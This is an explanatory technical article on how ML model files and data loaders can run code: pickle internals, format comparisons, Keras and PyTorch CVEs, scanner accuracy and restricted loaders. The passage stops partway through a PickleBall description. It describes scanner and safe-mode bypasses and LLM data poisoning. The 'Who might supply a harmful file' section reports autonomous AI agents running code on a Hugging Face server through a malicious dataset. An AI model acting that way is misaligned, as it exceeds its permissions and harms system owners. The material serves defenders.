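# Code execution risks in machine learning data loaders and model formats

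## Where outside files can run code in a machine learning pipeline

A machine learning pipeline is a chain of programs that uses models and data to produce a new model, a set of predictions or a test score. Training a large model is expensive, so engineers usually start from one that somebody else trained. They often test it on questions that somebody else wrote, and they download both the model and the questions from public websites. Some of these files can run code on the machine that opens them, including files that appear to contain only numbers, settings or text.

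Code execution here means running an outsider's instructions on a machine whose owner did not choose to run them. Whether this can happen depends at least as much on the program that opens the file as on the file itself.

### Models, datasets, loaders and hubs

A trained model consists of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, and an architecture, which is the sequence of calculations that uses them. While a program works with the model, both sit in memory as an object, which bundles values with the functions that act on them. Saving the model writes it to disk as a string of bytes. The resulting model file holds the weights and sometimes the architecture. Software called a loader later reads those bytes and rebuilds the object, possibly on someone else's computer. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pickleball*, describe the usual arrangement, in which one engineer trains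 and saves a model with a library such as PyTorch and another writes a program that loads it with the same library.

Loading a model requires code that defines its architecture as well as its trained weights. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models and other neural networks, starts from a configuration file that specifies details such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the library picks the architecture code that matches the configuration, builds a model with random weights, and then replaces them with the trained weights. The architecture code is usually part of the installed library, but for a custom model it comes from the model's author.

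A dataset is a collection of examples, such as exam questions with their answers. It also needs a loader to find the files, unpack them and turn them into rows.

A hub is a website that hosts models and datasets for others to download. The largest, run by Hugging Face, has over 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 2 million small applications. Each model or dataset has its own repository, a folder that keeps a version history and can hold files of any type. A model download can therefore include settings, templates and Python programs as well as the weights.

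*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's lifecycle into loading, inference (producing answers) and training. Attacks can act in any of these phases. Loading comes first, so an attack there succeeds even if the user deletes the model before using it for inference.

### Data, descriptions and programs

Kellas and colleagues tie the security of a format to its expressivity, meaning the range of operations that a file can make its loader perform. The least expressive formats hold passive data, which the loader copies into memory while doing little else. The standard example is Safetensors, which stores only arrays of numbers and a short description of them. A bug in the loader could still make such a file dangerous, but the format itself gives an attacker almost no operations to exploit.

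The riskiest files are programs. These include the Python source files in a model's repository. Files in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, don't look like programs, but each one is a list of instructions that Python carries out when it loads the file.

Some model files contain no code but determine which code already on the machine will run. A configuration file, for example, might list a model's layers by name, and the loader looks up each name and creates the matching layer. The risk depends on how widely the loader searches for each name. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) found that Keras, a library for building neural networks, searched too widely. Its newer model files describe the architecture in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. A crafted file could name an ordinary Python function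 in place of a layer, including one that starts other programs, and Keras would call it during loading. The paper concludes that JSON-based formats can end up behaving like code. Keras 3.9 restricted the search to a limited set of modules.

Many models can be shared as passive data, but some need custom code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* that researchers keep inventing components that a settings file cannot express, such as a new way of encoding word positions. Without the author's Python code, every user would have to rewrite the component. Custom code appeared in 1.74% of the model repositories they counted on Hugging Face, and in all of those on PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, two much smaller hubs. A rule against outside programs would therefore exclude few Hugging Face repositories, though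 it might matter more to users who want the newest architectures.

### Code execution, file disclosure and data poisoning

Code that runs during loading has the same permissions as any other program the user starts. It can read the user's files, delete them, or send them elsewhere.

File disclosure is a narrower risk, in which the loader returns the contents of files on its own machine but runs no outside code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-1669* (2026) documents a case in Keras (a CVE number identifies an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws). Keras can store weights in HDF5, a general format for scientific data, and an HDF5 file can refer to another file for part of its contents. Keras followed these references, so a crafted weights file could point to any file the process had permission to read, and that file's bytes would be loaded into the model's weights. Querying the model or saving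 a new copy then exposed those bytes.

An attacker gains from this flaw only if they can see the output, such as through public access to the running model or a re-saved copy on a hub. The stolen file might then contain a password or an access token, and the attacker may not need code execution. Keras's "safe mode" gave no protection because it covers rebuilding objects, not reading weights. GitLab lists versions 3.12.1 and 3.13.2 as fixed. NIST's *CVE-2026-1669 Detail* (2026) gives the affected range as 3.0.0 through 3.13.1, so an automatic check that relies on that range would wrongly flag 3.12.1.

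Data poisoning differs from code execution in that the attacker plants harmful examples in the training data to change what a model learns. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those documents are plain text, and opening one does nothing to the computer, but the harm appears later in the model's behaviour. Isolating the loader therefore doesn't prevent poisoning, and a dataset can still attack its loader after its examples have been checked for bad content.

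### An evaluation job, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a newly published chat model answers exam questions. The researcher uses lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program for this purpose, on a rented machine with a graphics processor. The job downloads the model, its tokenizer (which cuts text into the numbered pieces the model works with), a benchmark dataset and a prompt template, and finishes by writing a score. According to lm-evaluation-harness's *Concepts & Architecture*, a task definition turns each row of the dataset into a prompt, the model responds, and a scorer compares the responses with the correct answers.

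If the whole pipeline runs in one process under the researcher's account, with a hub token in its settings and a download folder shared with colleagues, code that gets in at any point can reach the account, the token and the folder. But the process needs different permissions at each point, so the permissions an owner could remove also differ.

1. The task file names the dataset and contains the prompt template. It can also do a good deal more. lm-evaluation-harness' *Task Configuration Reference* lets it include other settings files and call Python functions from its own folder, to prepare the data, build the prompts or calculate the score. A task file from outside, together with its folder, is a program. Reading it requires neither a network connection nor a credential, but the process normally has both.
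2. The dataset loader downloads, unpacks and parses the benchmark. Some datasets used to come with their own loading code. The harness now drops the option that permitted this if version 4.0 or later of Hugging Face's datasets library is present. The process needs the network here, a hub token if the dataset is private, and write access to the shared download folder.
3. Transformers reads the model's configuration. This ought to be a description and nothing more, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) records that in versions before 5.3.0 a crafted configuration file could make the library fetch Python code from another repository and run it. Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, reports that this worked even when the user had refused remote code, and that it put cloud credentials, login keys and access tokens at risk.
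4. If the model is a custom one, Python files from its repository run next. The harness has a single setting that permits this for models and datasets, and lm-evaluation-harness' *Evaluation Config* shows it as off by default. These files need the graphics processor and the weights. Few have an honest use for a credential.
5. The loader reads the weights, as passive data or as a program depending on the format. Once they are on disk this step needs no network. It does need permission to read files, which is all that the Keras flaw required.
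6. The tokenizer loads. Its vocabulary is data, but a repository can also supply tokenizer code in Python, which falls under the same consent setting. The tokenizer also carries the chat template, a short text that controls how a conversation becomes the single string that the model reads. The researcher never asked for this template by name.
7. A template engine, a program that fills in the blanks in a text, combines the task's template with each row of the dataset. If the researcher has switched chat templates on, it then applies the model's own. Templates can contain loops and conditions, so the engine evaluates them and does not merely paste words. At this point the process holds the questions and the correct answers in memory.
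8. The model responds, and the scorer usually just compares text. Some tasks, though, execute Python as part of the test, and the harness asks the user to confirm that they understand the risk. If the Python is the model's own answer to a coding question, then a stranger's weights have written the program. It runs beside the answer key and the scores.
9. The job writes its results to a folder and can also send them to the hub or to Weights & Biases, a service that records experiments. No outside file needs interpreting here. But uploading requires credentials with permission to write, and in a single process those credentials were probably present from the first step.

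Almost none of these points is designed to run outside code when a job uses the default settings, a task file that ships with the harness, and a standard architecture stored as safetensors. The remaining risk comes from flaws like the two CVEs above, which are a reason to keep the libraries up to date. The job becomes much riskier when someone turns on a permission to get one model to load and then leaves it on.

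### Who might supply a harmful file

Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who copies a harmless model, changes its code and uploads the result as an improved version. The attacker needs only an account to do this. Digregorio and colleagues cite monitoring that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face in three months. That is a tiny share of the millions of models on the site, but the monitoring looked only for known techniques. They also note that an attacker can send the file by email or through cloud storage instead of using the hub.

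An attacker who hijacks a trusted account can do more damage, because the harmful version appears in a repository that people already use, with its reputation and download count intact. Hugging Face advises users of custom models to request an exact revision, so that later changes to the code don't reach them. This protects them if the account is hijacked after they choose the revision, but not if that revision was already harmful.

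An attacker can also alter a copy of a file instead of the original, whether on a company's mirror, in transit, or in the folder where a library caches downloads. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a flaw that makes this easier. In versions 4.49.0 through 5.8.1, one function saved a repository's Python file to the local cache before asking the user for consent. If the user refused, the code did not run, but the file stayed in the cache. CERT/CC warns that where jobs reuse the cache, a later load that the user does trust could use the file. No patch was available when the note was published on September 1, 2026.

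Any of these attackers could be an AI agent, a model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a command line. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July an autonomous agent system used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, and OpenAI (2026) has acknowledged that the agents were its own models. An agent can open an account or use a stolen token much as a person can. It may also have more direct access than a human attacker. If a pipeline tests agents and gives them write access to a shared download folder, the agent under test can already alter the copies that other jobs will load.

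Some harmful files come from careless authors rather than attackers. A model's author may leave a password in the published code or have the code download a file without verifying it, and someone else can exploit the mistake later.

### The inventory to draw up first

Before choosing formats or buying a scanner, a pipeline's owner needs a list of what the pipeline opens. The model's name alone is not enough to make that list. Digregorio and colleagues observe that when only the weights are shared, users must still get the architecture, custom layers, preprocessing code and supporting packages from somewhere, and must trust those sources instead. For the evaluation job above, the list might begin like this.

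| Item | Kind of file | Easy to overlook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task file and its folder | Program | Other settings files that it includes |
| Dataset | Data, description or program, depending on its format and loader | The version of the datasets library |
| Model configuration | Description | Other repositories that it points to |
| Architecture code | Program | The packages that it imports |
| Weights | Data in safetensors, a program in pickle | References to other files on the disk |
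| Tokenizer | Data, plus a template and sometimes a program | The chat template |
| Download cache | Whatever earlier jobs left there | Every person, job and agent that can write to it |

Each item should also be listed with its source, exact revision, loader and loader version, because one loader can run code from a file that another only reads as data. If the item needed a setting that permits outside code, its entry should include that setting and who turned it on.

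The owner should then record the account the process runs under, the credentials it holds and what each one permits, the addresses it can contact, and the storage it shares with other jobs. The record should also include where the outputs go, because a re-saved model can carry a disclosed file out. Anything the owner cannot classify should be recorded as a program until someone has found out what its loader does with it.

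## Choosing a model file format

The same weights can usually be stored in several formats, and many authors publish them in more than one. Pickle gives a file the most control over what the loading program does, and several of the alternatives were created to avoid this.

### How a pickle file works

A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for the pickle machine, a small interpreter inside Python. The instructions add values to the top of a stack or remove them from it. According to *Never a dill moment*, a 2021 article from the security company Trail of Bits, the machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. It runs through the instructions once, and the value on top of the stack at the end is the loaded object.

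To store a plain list of numbers, a pickle file needs only instructions that push the numbers onto a stack and collect them into a list. An object of a programmer-defined class needs additional instructions. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* gives a harmless example, an object of a class called Data that contains only the text "42". The saved file is 62 bytes long.

1. The machine pushes two pieces of text, the name of a module (a unit of Python code) and the name of the class.
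2. An import instruction takes both names off the stack, finds the class on the user's machine and pushes it.
3. A create instruction takes the class and makes a blank object from it.
4. The machine builds a small dictionary that pairs the label "important_stuff" with "42".
5. A build instruction copies the dictionary's contents into the blank object.
6. A stop instruction ends the program, and the loader returns the object.

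A pickle file doesn't contain the code for the classes of the objects saved in it. According to Python's official *pickle* documentation, this is deliberate, so that a programmer can fix a bug in a class and still load objects saved before the fix. But loading the file then requires importing classes by name, and importing a Python module runs the code in it.

Copying values into a blank object doesn't work for everything, so a class can name a function that rebuilds its objects and the arguments to pass to it. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a tensor (an array of numbers) whose class names a function that reads weights from a separate file. Saving the tensor writes the names of the function and the file into the pickle, and loading it calls the function. *PEP 307* (van Rossum and Peters, 2003) defines loading as calling the stored function with the stored arguments to produce the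 object.

An attacker needs only these instructions. The attacker can write a pickle file without Python's own saving routine, and its instructions can name any function that the user's machine can import, including functions that start other programs. The pickle machine cannot determine whether a function belongs to the model. The instructions lack loops and conditions, but this offers no protection because the function they call is ordinary Python and has no such limits. The call happens before the loader returns an object that someone could inspect. Python's developers cannot patch this as a bug, because a pickle machine that never called functions could not load many legitimate models.

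### Two decades of warnings

Python's developers once tried to restrict these calls. Version 2.2 refused to call a function during loading unless someone had marked it as safe. Even so, section 3.14.6 of the manual, *Security*, said it was never a good idea to load a pickle of dubious origin. Van Rossum and Peters removed the checks from version 2.3, arguing that they gave "a false sense of security" because nobody had done the audit needed to show that they worked, and known bugs made them easy to bypass. A warning replaced the checks, and today's documentation reads: "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust."

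Detailed public accounts of attacks appeared in 2011. In March, the blog Made of Bugs published what its author, the engineer Nelson Elhage, considers one of the first public write-ups of an attack on a system that accepted pickles. In August, the Black Hat talk *Sour Pickles* covered the subject at length and called running arbitrary Python functions a "known capability" of the pickle module.

Ten years after that warning, Trail of Bits inspected several machine learning libraries and found none that limited which functions a pickle could call. The company reported this to the maintainers of PyTorch and PyTorch Hub in January 2021. They replied that they would consider adding warnings, and that users were responsible for checking where a third-party model came from. PyTorch has since added a loader that permits only a fixed list of operations, and made it the default in version 2.6.

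### Formats that store numbers

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a file consists of a JSON header of up to 100 megabytes that describes each array, followed by the raw numbers. The format has no place to put a function, so the loader doesn't need to look one up. The loader can also map arrays straight from the disk and read one without the rest, which makes loading fast and gave people a reason to switch besides security. Safetensors is now the default format for models on the hub. In April 2026 it became a project of the PyTorch Foundation, and its developers are working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch itself may use it to save models.

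*Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) is the main public audit of the safetensors library. Two consultants from Trail of Bits spent a week on the code and reported ten findings, three of medium severity and none of high severity. The most notable was that the library did not check whether a file ended where its last array ended. Someone could append data to make a file that was valid in two formats, which two pipelines would read as different models. The auditors also found that the header was loosely specified. Some JSON readers accept a header that lists the same name twice and others reject it, so different safetensors readers could load different arrays from the same file.

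Neither problem runs code, but both matter to anyone who tests a model in one program and deploys it in another, because the deployed weights might differ from the tested ones. EleutherAI was one of the organisations that ordered the audit. Its *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the developers fixed the missing check and the imprecise parts of the specification, and that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to code execution. The audit is modest evidence because it was a week's work on a single version from 2023. A better argument for safetensors is that its loader does very little.

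A format without code still needs a parser, the part of the loader that interprets the bytes, and parsers have bugs. The file records each array's size and starting position, and a careless parser uses these values without checking them. In languages such as C and C++, a false size can make the program write outside the memory it has reserved, which attackers can sometimes exploit to execute code. The safetensors library uses Rust, which prevents most errors of this type. The auditors rated its memory safety as strong but its arithmetic and input checking as weak.

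The parser is also the main concern with GGUF, a format introduced in August 2023 for running language models quickly. A GGUF file holds the weights together with the model's settings and vocabulary, and often a chat template, so one file can replace a folder. Kellas and colleagues know of no dangerous operations in the format, but that judgement doesn't cover the programs that read it. The best-known reader, llama.cpp, is written in C and C++, so an owner who accepts GGUF files from outside should install its security updates promptly. Converting a model to GGUF often involves rounding its weights to fewer bits to save memory, which can change its test scores.

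### Formats that describe a calculation

Safetensors leaves out the model's architecture. Some other formats include it so that a single file can restore a working model. The risk of code execution then depends on how the file represents the model's computation.

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) stores a graph of operations from a predefined set. For this reason, Digregorio and colleagues consider code execution unlikely, although external libraries can add operations to the set. They note that the documentation of scikit-learn, a library for classical machine learning, describes ONNX as the "most secure solution" for saving a model. However, conversion discards the original Python object and its custom code, many scikit-learn models have no converter, and the converted model is much better suited to making predictions than to further training.

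SavedModel, the native format of Google's TensorFlow library, also stores a graph, but with a far larger range of operations. Researchers disagree about how safe it is. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) calls it inherently more secure than pickle because it separates a model's structure from its execution and cannot run arbitrary Python directly. Digregorio and colleagues class it among the formats that allow code execution by design, and note that TensorFlow's developers describe loading an untrusted SavedModel as insecure. They also cite research in which TensorFlow's ordinary operations gave a model access to files and the network while it ran. Both views can be true, since a graph can be a harmful program without containing any Python. A pipeline's owner should take the cautious view and treat a SavedModel as a program.

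Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks that used SavedModel or ONNX. This may mean only that pickle gives attackers an easier target.

TorchScript is PyTorch's format for models that must run without Python, and it stores the model's code along with its weights. Kellas and colleagues list it with pickle and HDF5 among the formats that allow executable content when a model is loaded.

Keras shows how hard it is to make an expressive format safe by adding checks. Besides the JSON description, its current archive format allows Lambda layers, which can contain arbitrary Python code. Safe mode, on by default, is meant to block them. After Keras 3.9 stopped files from naming ordinary Python functions as layers, Digregorio and colleagues found that a file could still misuse functions within Keras itself and could switch safe mode off. They then found that safe mode had no effect on models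 in the older HDF5 format, and that Keras gave no warning of this. Google's security team declined to treat that as a flaw, saying safe mode was not "reliable enough to be a security boundary", but the Keras developers fixed it in version 3.11.3.

The same researchers found three code-execution flaws in Skops, which stores scikit-learn models in JSON. XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, also uses JSON but carries much less risk. All its models share one fixed structure, so its files don't need to include class or function names.

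| Format | What a file can store | Can loading call code? | Audits and disclosed flaws | What conversion to it loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pickle | Almost any Python object | Yes, by design | Official warning since 2003 | Little, but files break easily when the code changes |
| Safetensors | Named arrays and a short description | No | 2023 audit with no code-execution flaw and three medium findings | Architecture, nested structures, Python objects |
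| GGUF | Weights, settings, vocabulary, often a chat template | Not by design | No dangerous operations known in the format; parsers need updates | Often some numerical precision |
| ONNX | Weights and a graph of predefined operations | Unlikely, unless external libraries add operations | Open to abuse in specific settings | Python classes, custom code, ease of further training |
| SavedModel | Weights, a graph of TensorFlow operations, extra files | Treat as yes; the graph can reach files and the network when it runs | TensorFlow's developers call untrusted models insecure | The original Python objects |
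| TorchScript | Weights and the model's code | Yes | Listed by researchers among the formats with executable content | Python features that it does not support |
| Keras archive | Weights, a JSON description, sometimes Python code | Yes, if safe mode is off or fails | Several code-execution flaws in 2025 | Code for custom layers |
| Keras HDF5 | Weights alone, or a whole model | Yes for a whole model | Safe mode ineffective before 3.11.3; file disclosure in 2026 | The architecture, if the file holds weights alone |

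### What conversion can and cannot fix

Converting a model to safetensors removes any code from the file. A model with a standard architecture loses little in the conversion, but a custom one still needs its author's Python files, and whoever loads it has to decide whether to trust those files.

Converting a model to safetensors still requires opening the original file. Dahlgren and colleagues found that the conversion script in the safetensors repository loaded pickle files without restrictions, so a malicious model could run code on the machine converting it. The script's documentation correctly described the new file as safe but did not warn users about the old one. Services that convert uploaded models face the same danger on a larger scale.

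Converting a pickle file to safetensors does not undo what the pickle's code has already done. Trail of Bits notes that this code can change the model's weights during loading, and can make the change depend on the time of day or the computer's name. A converter would save the altered weights in a valid safetensors file. Conversion protects the machines that load the new file, but it does not ensure that the model will behave as intended.

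### How common each format is

Kellas and colleagues measured model formats on Hugging Face ten times between January 2023 and March 2025, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. The number of these repositories grew from 2,296 to 16,661. In the last measurement, about 44.9% of them contained a pickle file. Those with pickle files had 2.1 billion downloads a month, and the figure was still rising. Over 400 million of those downloads, or roughly 19%, came from repositories with no safetensors copy, which included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

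The 2.1 billion figure overstates how often people load a pickle because it counts repository downloads. About 1.7 billion of those were from repositories that also offered safetensors, which Transformers prefers when both are present. The remaining 400 million is a better estimate of how many downloads left the user no choice. Kellas and colleagues also identified formats by file extension, which is not always reliable.

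*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) has newer figures for a different group, 10,023 repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) held a total of 9,544 pickle files. The most popular file, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month. The researchers checked the contents of suspected files that had no valid Hugging Face scan result, and they excluded 580 files that did not need pickle.

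The earlier figure for pickle's share, 44.9%, includes popular repositories of every age, while the later figure, 9.3%, includes only new repositories, so the difference doesn't measure a fall in pickle's overall share. It still suggests that developers of new models choose pickle much less often. Older models remain in use, though, and a pipeline that depends on them will have to handle pickle files for years.

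### Why pickle persists

Elhage returned to the subject in 2023, after working in machine learning for some years. Made of Bugs' *What's with ML software and pickles?* partly defends pickle. A researcher trying out a new architecture has to send it to a cluster, save snapshots in case the hardware fails, and reload the results later. Pickle does all of this in one step, even for custom components, and the researcher doesn't have to design a file format first. Most experiments fail and nobody opens their files again, so it hardly matters that a pickle may stop loading when the code changes. The security risk is also low if the same few people write and read the files.

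According to Elhage, using pickle becomes a problem when the habit spreads from private experiments to shared tools. PyTorch adopted pickle for its standard files, although most of them need only lists and dictionaries of text and tensors. Safetensors can hold the tensors, but only as a single flat list of named arrays, and researchers often want nested dictionaries or extra information in the same file.

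Inertia also keeps pickle in use. PyTorch is the main framework for developing models, and its users are familiar with its file format. Conversion between formats sometimes fails. Hugging Face has an automatic tool that offers authors a safetensors copy of their model, but most ignore it. Derived models also reintroduce pickle. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 with an added pickle file that recorded the training settings, although the original developers had released all three models in safetensors.

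Many authors who convert their models to safetensors keep the old pickle file for users with older software, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. The pickle is still as risky as before, and which file a program opens depends on its version, its settings and the library it uses. A tool that calls PyTorch's loader directly may open the pickle without looking for the safetensors copy. The two files are also not guaranteed to hold the same weights, so testing one reveals little about the other. A job that downloads the whole repository puts the pickle into the shared cache, where another job may open it.

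### Accept, convert or refuse

Safetensors should be the default format. GGUF is acceptable if the program that reads it is up to date, and ONNX is acceptable if the model uses only the predefined operations. In each case, the architecture should come from an installed library. The pipeline should download only the files it needs, and the loader should stop with an error if the safetensors file is missing rather than fall back on a pickle. Users should check a file's contents as well as its name, because PyTorch files ending in .pt, .pth or .bin usually hold a pickle, and NumPy files sometimes do.

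Engineers should convert a pickle, a TorchScript file or a whole model in HDF5 only if the pipeline needs that particular model and its author offers no safer copy. They should assume the file will run code during conversion, and so use a temporary machine with no credentials, network connection or shared storage, and a restricted loader if the model allows it. They should keep only the new file, compare its test scores with the published ones, and record which original it came from before deleting the machine.

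Users should refuse a file if its format is unknown, or if loading it requires removing restrictions on a machine that holds credentials or other people's work. They should also refuse a SavedModel from an unfamiliar source and a Keras model that loads only with safe mode off. A model important enough for an exception is still a program and should be reviewed as one.

A team can keep its own training snapshots in pickle as long as nobody outside the team can write to the folder that holds them. Python's documentation suggests signing files to reveal tampering, and the team has to check the signature before loading the file. Elhage proposes a list of approved pickles, each identified by a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's bytes, with the loader rejecting everything else. The team would still have to decide whether to trust each file, but only once, and the loader would reject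 the file if it later changed.

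## Scanning model files and restricting what they may do

Some pipelines depend on a model that exists only as a pickle file. Two kinds of tool reduce the risk of using such a file. A scanner inspects the file before loading and reports anything that looks dangerous. A restricted loader opens the file but performs only the operations on a fixed list, and stops with an error when it reaches any other.

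### Scanners and lists of forbidden functions

Pickle instructions normally name the functions they use, so a scanner can collect the names without running the file. Hugging Face does this for every pickle file uploaded to its hub. It displays the names beside the file and highlights the suspicious ones. The hub also runs ClamAV, a general antivirus program, but the company warns that ClamAV doesn't cover pickle attacks.

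Hugging Face's scanner is PickleScan, and the security company Protect AI makes ModelScan. Both rely heavily on a denylist of functions that a model should not call.

A denylist is always incomplete, because a pickle file can call any function in Python or in any package on the machine, and nobody has reviewed them all. Someone has to recognise a function as dangerous before listing it, and every new package or version can add functions that the list's maintainers have never seen. Hugging Face says that it does not actively audit Python packages and that its scan is "not 100% foolproof". Harmful models have passed hub scanners, and CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable 'pickles'* describes one case, which the security company ReversingLabs reported in February 2025.

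A longer list would catch more attacks, but it would also flag more harmless models, because many functions have both legitimate and harmful uses. One example is getattr, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found that all were harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, that used getattr to rebuild part of the network. Hugging Face had labelled another 2,998 files "caution", about a third of the 8,859 with a valid scan result. Users who see warnings on a third of files will probably start to ignore them.

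### Looking at what the functions do

A function's name alone is not enough to determine whether a file is harmful, so some newer scanners examine how the file uses the function. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, follows the pickle instructions one at a time without executing the risky ones. When a file would import or call an unfamiliar function, DITTO records the step and its inputs instead. It then discards the routine steps and passes the rest to a language model, which judges whether they look like normal steps for rebuilding a model.

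On a benchmark of 959 benign and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught all the malicious ones and wrongly flagged an average of seven benign ones, or 0.7%. PickleScan also caught every malicious file it could scan, but wrongly flagged 28.7% of the benign ones. ModelScan wrongly flagged only 4.9% but missed seven malicious files. DITTO is slower, taking about four seconds per file, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the other scanners.

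DITTO's accuracy depends on the language model it uses. It missed 24 of the 92 malicious files when GPT-4.1-nano replaced the default model, and made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. The files that GPT-4.1-nano missed were demonstrations, such as one that runs a command only to print a message, so the difference in results is partly due to what each model classifies as malicious. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker might mislead the language model. DITTO therefore keeps a record of its steps so that a person can check its verdict.

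Another approach is to load the model on an isolated machine and monitor what it does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, which loads a model, runs it on made-up input and records the model's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or contacting another computer. It raises an alarm only if those requests match a known pattern of attack. Of 41 malicious models that ModelShield had found on Hugging Face, ModelScan detected 29%, PickleScan 56%, Trail of Bits' scanner Fickling 80% and a fourth scanner, ModelAudit, 93%. The comparison favours ModelShield because the 41 exclude any malicious models it missed.

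ModelShield can only detect behaviour that occurs while it is monitoring. It may miss code that waits for a certain date or input, needs a package that the test machine lacks, or targets Windows, since ModelShield runs on Linux. Ali and Case recommend using it alongside scanners that read the file. ModelShield also has to run the suspect code to assess it, so the test machine should hold no sensitive data.

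Any scanner can also fail to produce a result, and a pipeline that treats a missing result as a pass will accept the file unchecked. ModelScan produced a result for only 833 of the 1,051 files in Qin and colleagues' benchmark, and their error rates exclude the files that a scanner could not analyse. *Beyond F1* (2026), an evaluation of model scanners, measures coverage and completion as well as false alarms.

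### PyTorch's restricted loader

A restricted loader permits only the functions on an allowlist, so its developers don't have to predict which functions an attacker might try. They still need to anticipate which functions legitimate models use, because a loader with a short list will reject many harmless files.

PyTorch's version is an option called weights_only, which has been on by default since release 2.6. According to PyTorch's documentation, the default does not apply when the calling program supplies its own pickle module. The developers announced the new default in *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice by mikaylagawarecki. Files that hold plain tensors under their names, the usual way to store weights, should load as before. A file that holds a whole model object now fails to load. To load NumPy arrays and various other objects, the user has to add the necessary functions and classes to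 the allowlist.

Kellas and colleagues measured how often PyTorch's default list of permitted functions would block files from popular repositories. From the 4,553 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files, they took the 1,500 most downloaded and extracted the names of the functions in each file. This worked for 1,426 repositories. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one file used a function that was not on the list. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Only 36 different functions accounted for all the blocked files, and many came from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

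A few libraries may account for many of the benign models that PyTorch's restricted loader refuses. In a separate test, Kellas and colleagues tried the loader on 252 benign models from 16 libraries. It loaded every model from 12 libraries and none from the other four, which were flair (text processing), PyAnnote (speech) and two generations of YOLO. Overall, it refused 95 models, or 37.7%. That is far above 15.4% because the researchers chose libraries that define their own model classes, and because 51 of the models came from the newer YOLO library alone.

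Some libraries switch the restriction off. Flair's loading function does so for all of its models, including one with over a million downloads. A user who follows that model's instructions loads it without restrictions, perhaps unknowingly. Hugging Face's scanner flags some of the functions in the file, but Kellas and colleagues concluded that the model was harmless after reviewing it and flair's source code by hand, which few users would do for every model.

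Users also turn the restriction off themselves. In *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user had already permitted one function by hand and still could not load a file. The error message listed two options, and the first was to turn the restriction off, with a warning to do so only if the user trusted the source. Turning it off takes a few seconds, whereas permitting functions individually can take several attempts and requires a judgement about each one. Some harmless models also need functions that attackers can use, such as getattr, and permitting those weakens the protection.

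A pipeline's owner should therefore check that the restriction is on for every load, in both the team's own code and the libraries it uses. The PyTorch notice recommends TorchFix, a tool that finds calls that don't specify the setting. Those calls are safe only if the installed version turns the restriction on by default.

### Two flaws in the restricted loader

Bugs in the loader can defeat the restriction. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* records that in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a crafted model could run commands on the user's machine even when the caller had asked for restricted loading. Version 2.6.0 fixed this. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives a publication date of 18 April 2025 and rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

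The flaw also made a fix in vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, ineffective. vLLM's developers had turned on PyTorch's restricted loading after an earlier report of code execution. Corgea's *CVE-2025-24357 Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass* explains that this did not solve the problem on PyTorch versions before 2.6.0. Anyone who had updated vLLM but still used one of those versions remained exposed.

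A later flaw also affects PyTorch 2.6.0. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), published on 27 January, a crafted file can corrupt the program's memory during restricted loading, which might let an attacker execute code. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) gives 2.10.0 as the first fixed version and includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which recorded no exploitation as of 30 January 2026. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch 2.6.0 package in Debian's trixie release as vulnerable.

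Version 2.10.0 is therefore the minimum for anyone who relies on restricted loading, and a check for "2.6 or later" is out of date. Qin and colleagues write that nobody has found a way to combine the functions on PyTorch's allowlist into an attack. That is weak reassurance for a loader with two disclosed flaws, because an attacker needs only one weakness, in either the list or the code that enforces it.

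### PickleBall's separate list for each library

PyTorch applies the same allowlist to every model. PickleBall, a system built by Kellas and colleagues, makes one for each type of model by analysing the source code of the library that defines that type. The program that trained and saved a particular model is rarely public, but the library is. Its class definitions largely determine what a benign model can contain, because the library must be able to use the loaded model.

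The analysis starts with the class of the model itself and works through a queue.

1. PickleBall takes a class from the queue and checks whether it names a special function for rebuilding its objects.
2. If it does, PickleBall permits pickle files to import and call that function. It adds the types of the function's inputs to the queue.
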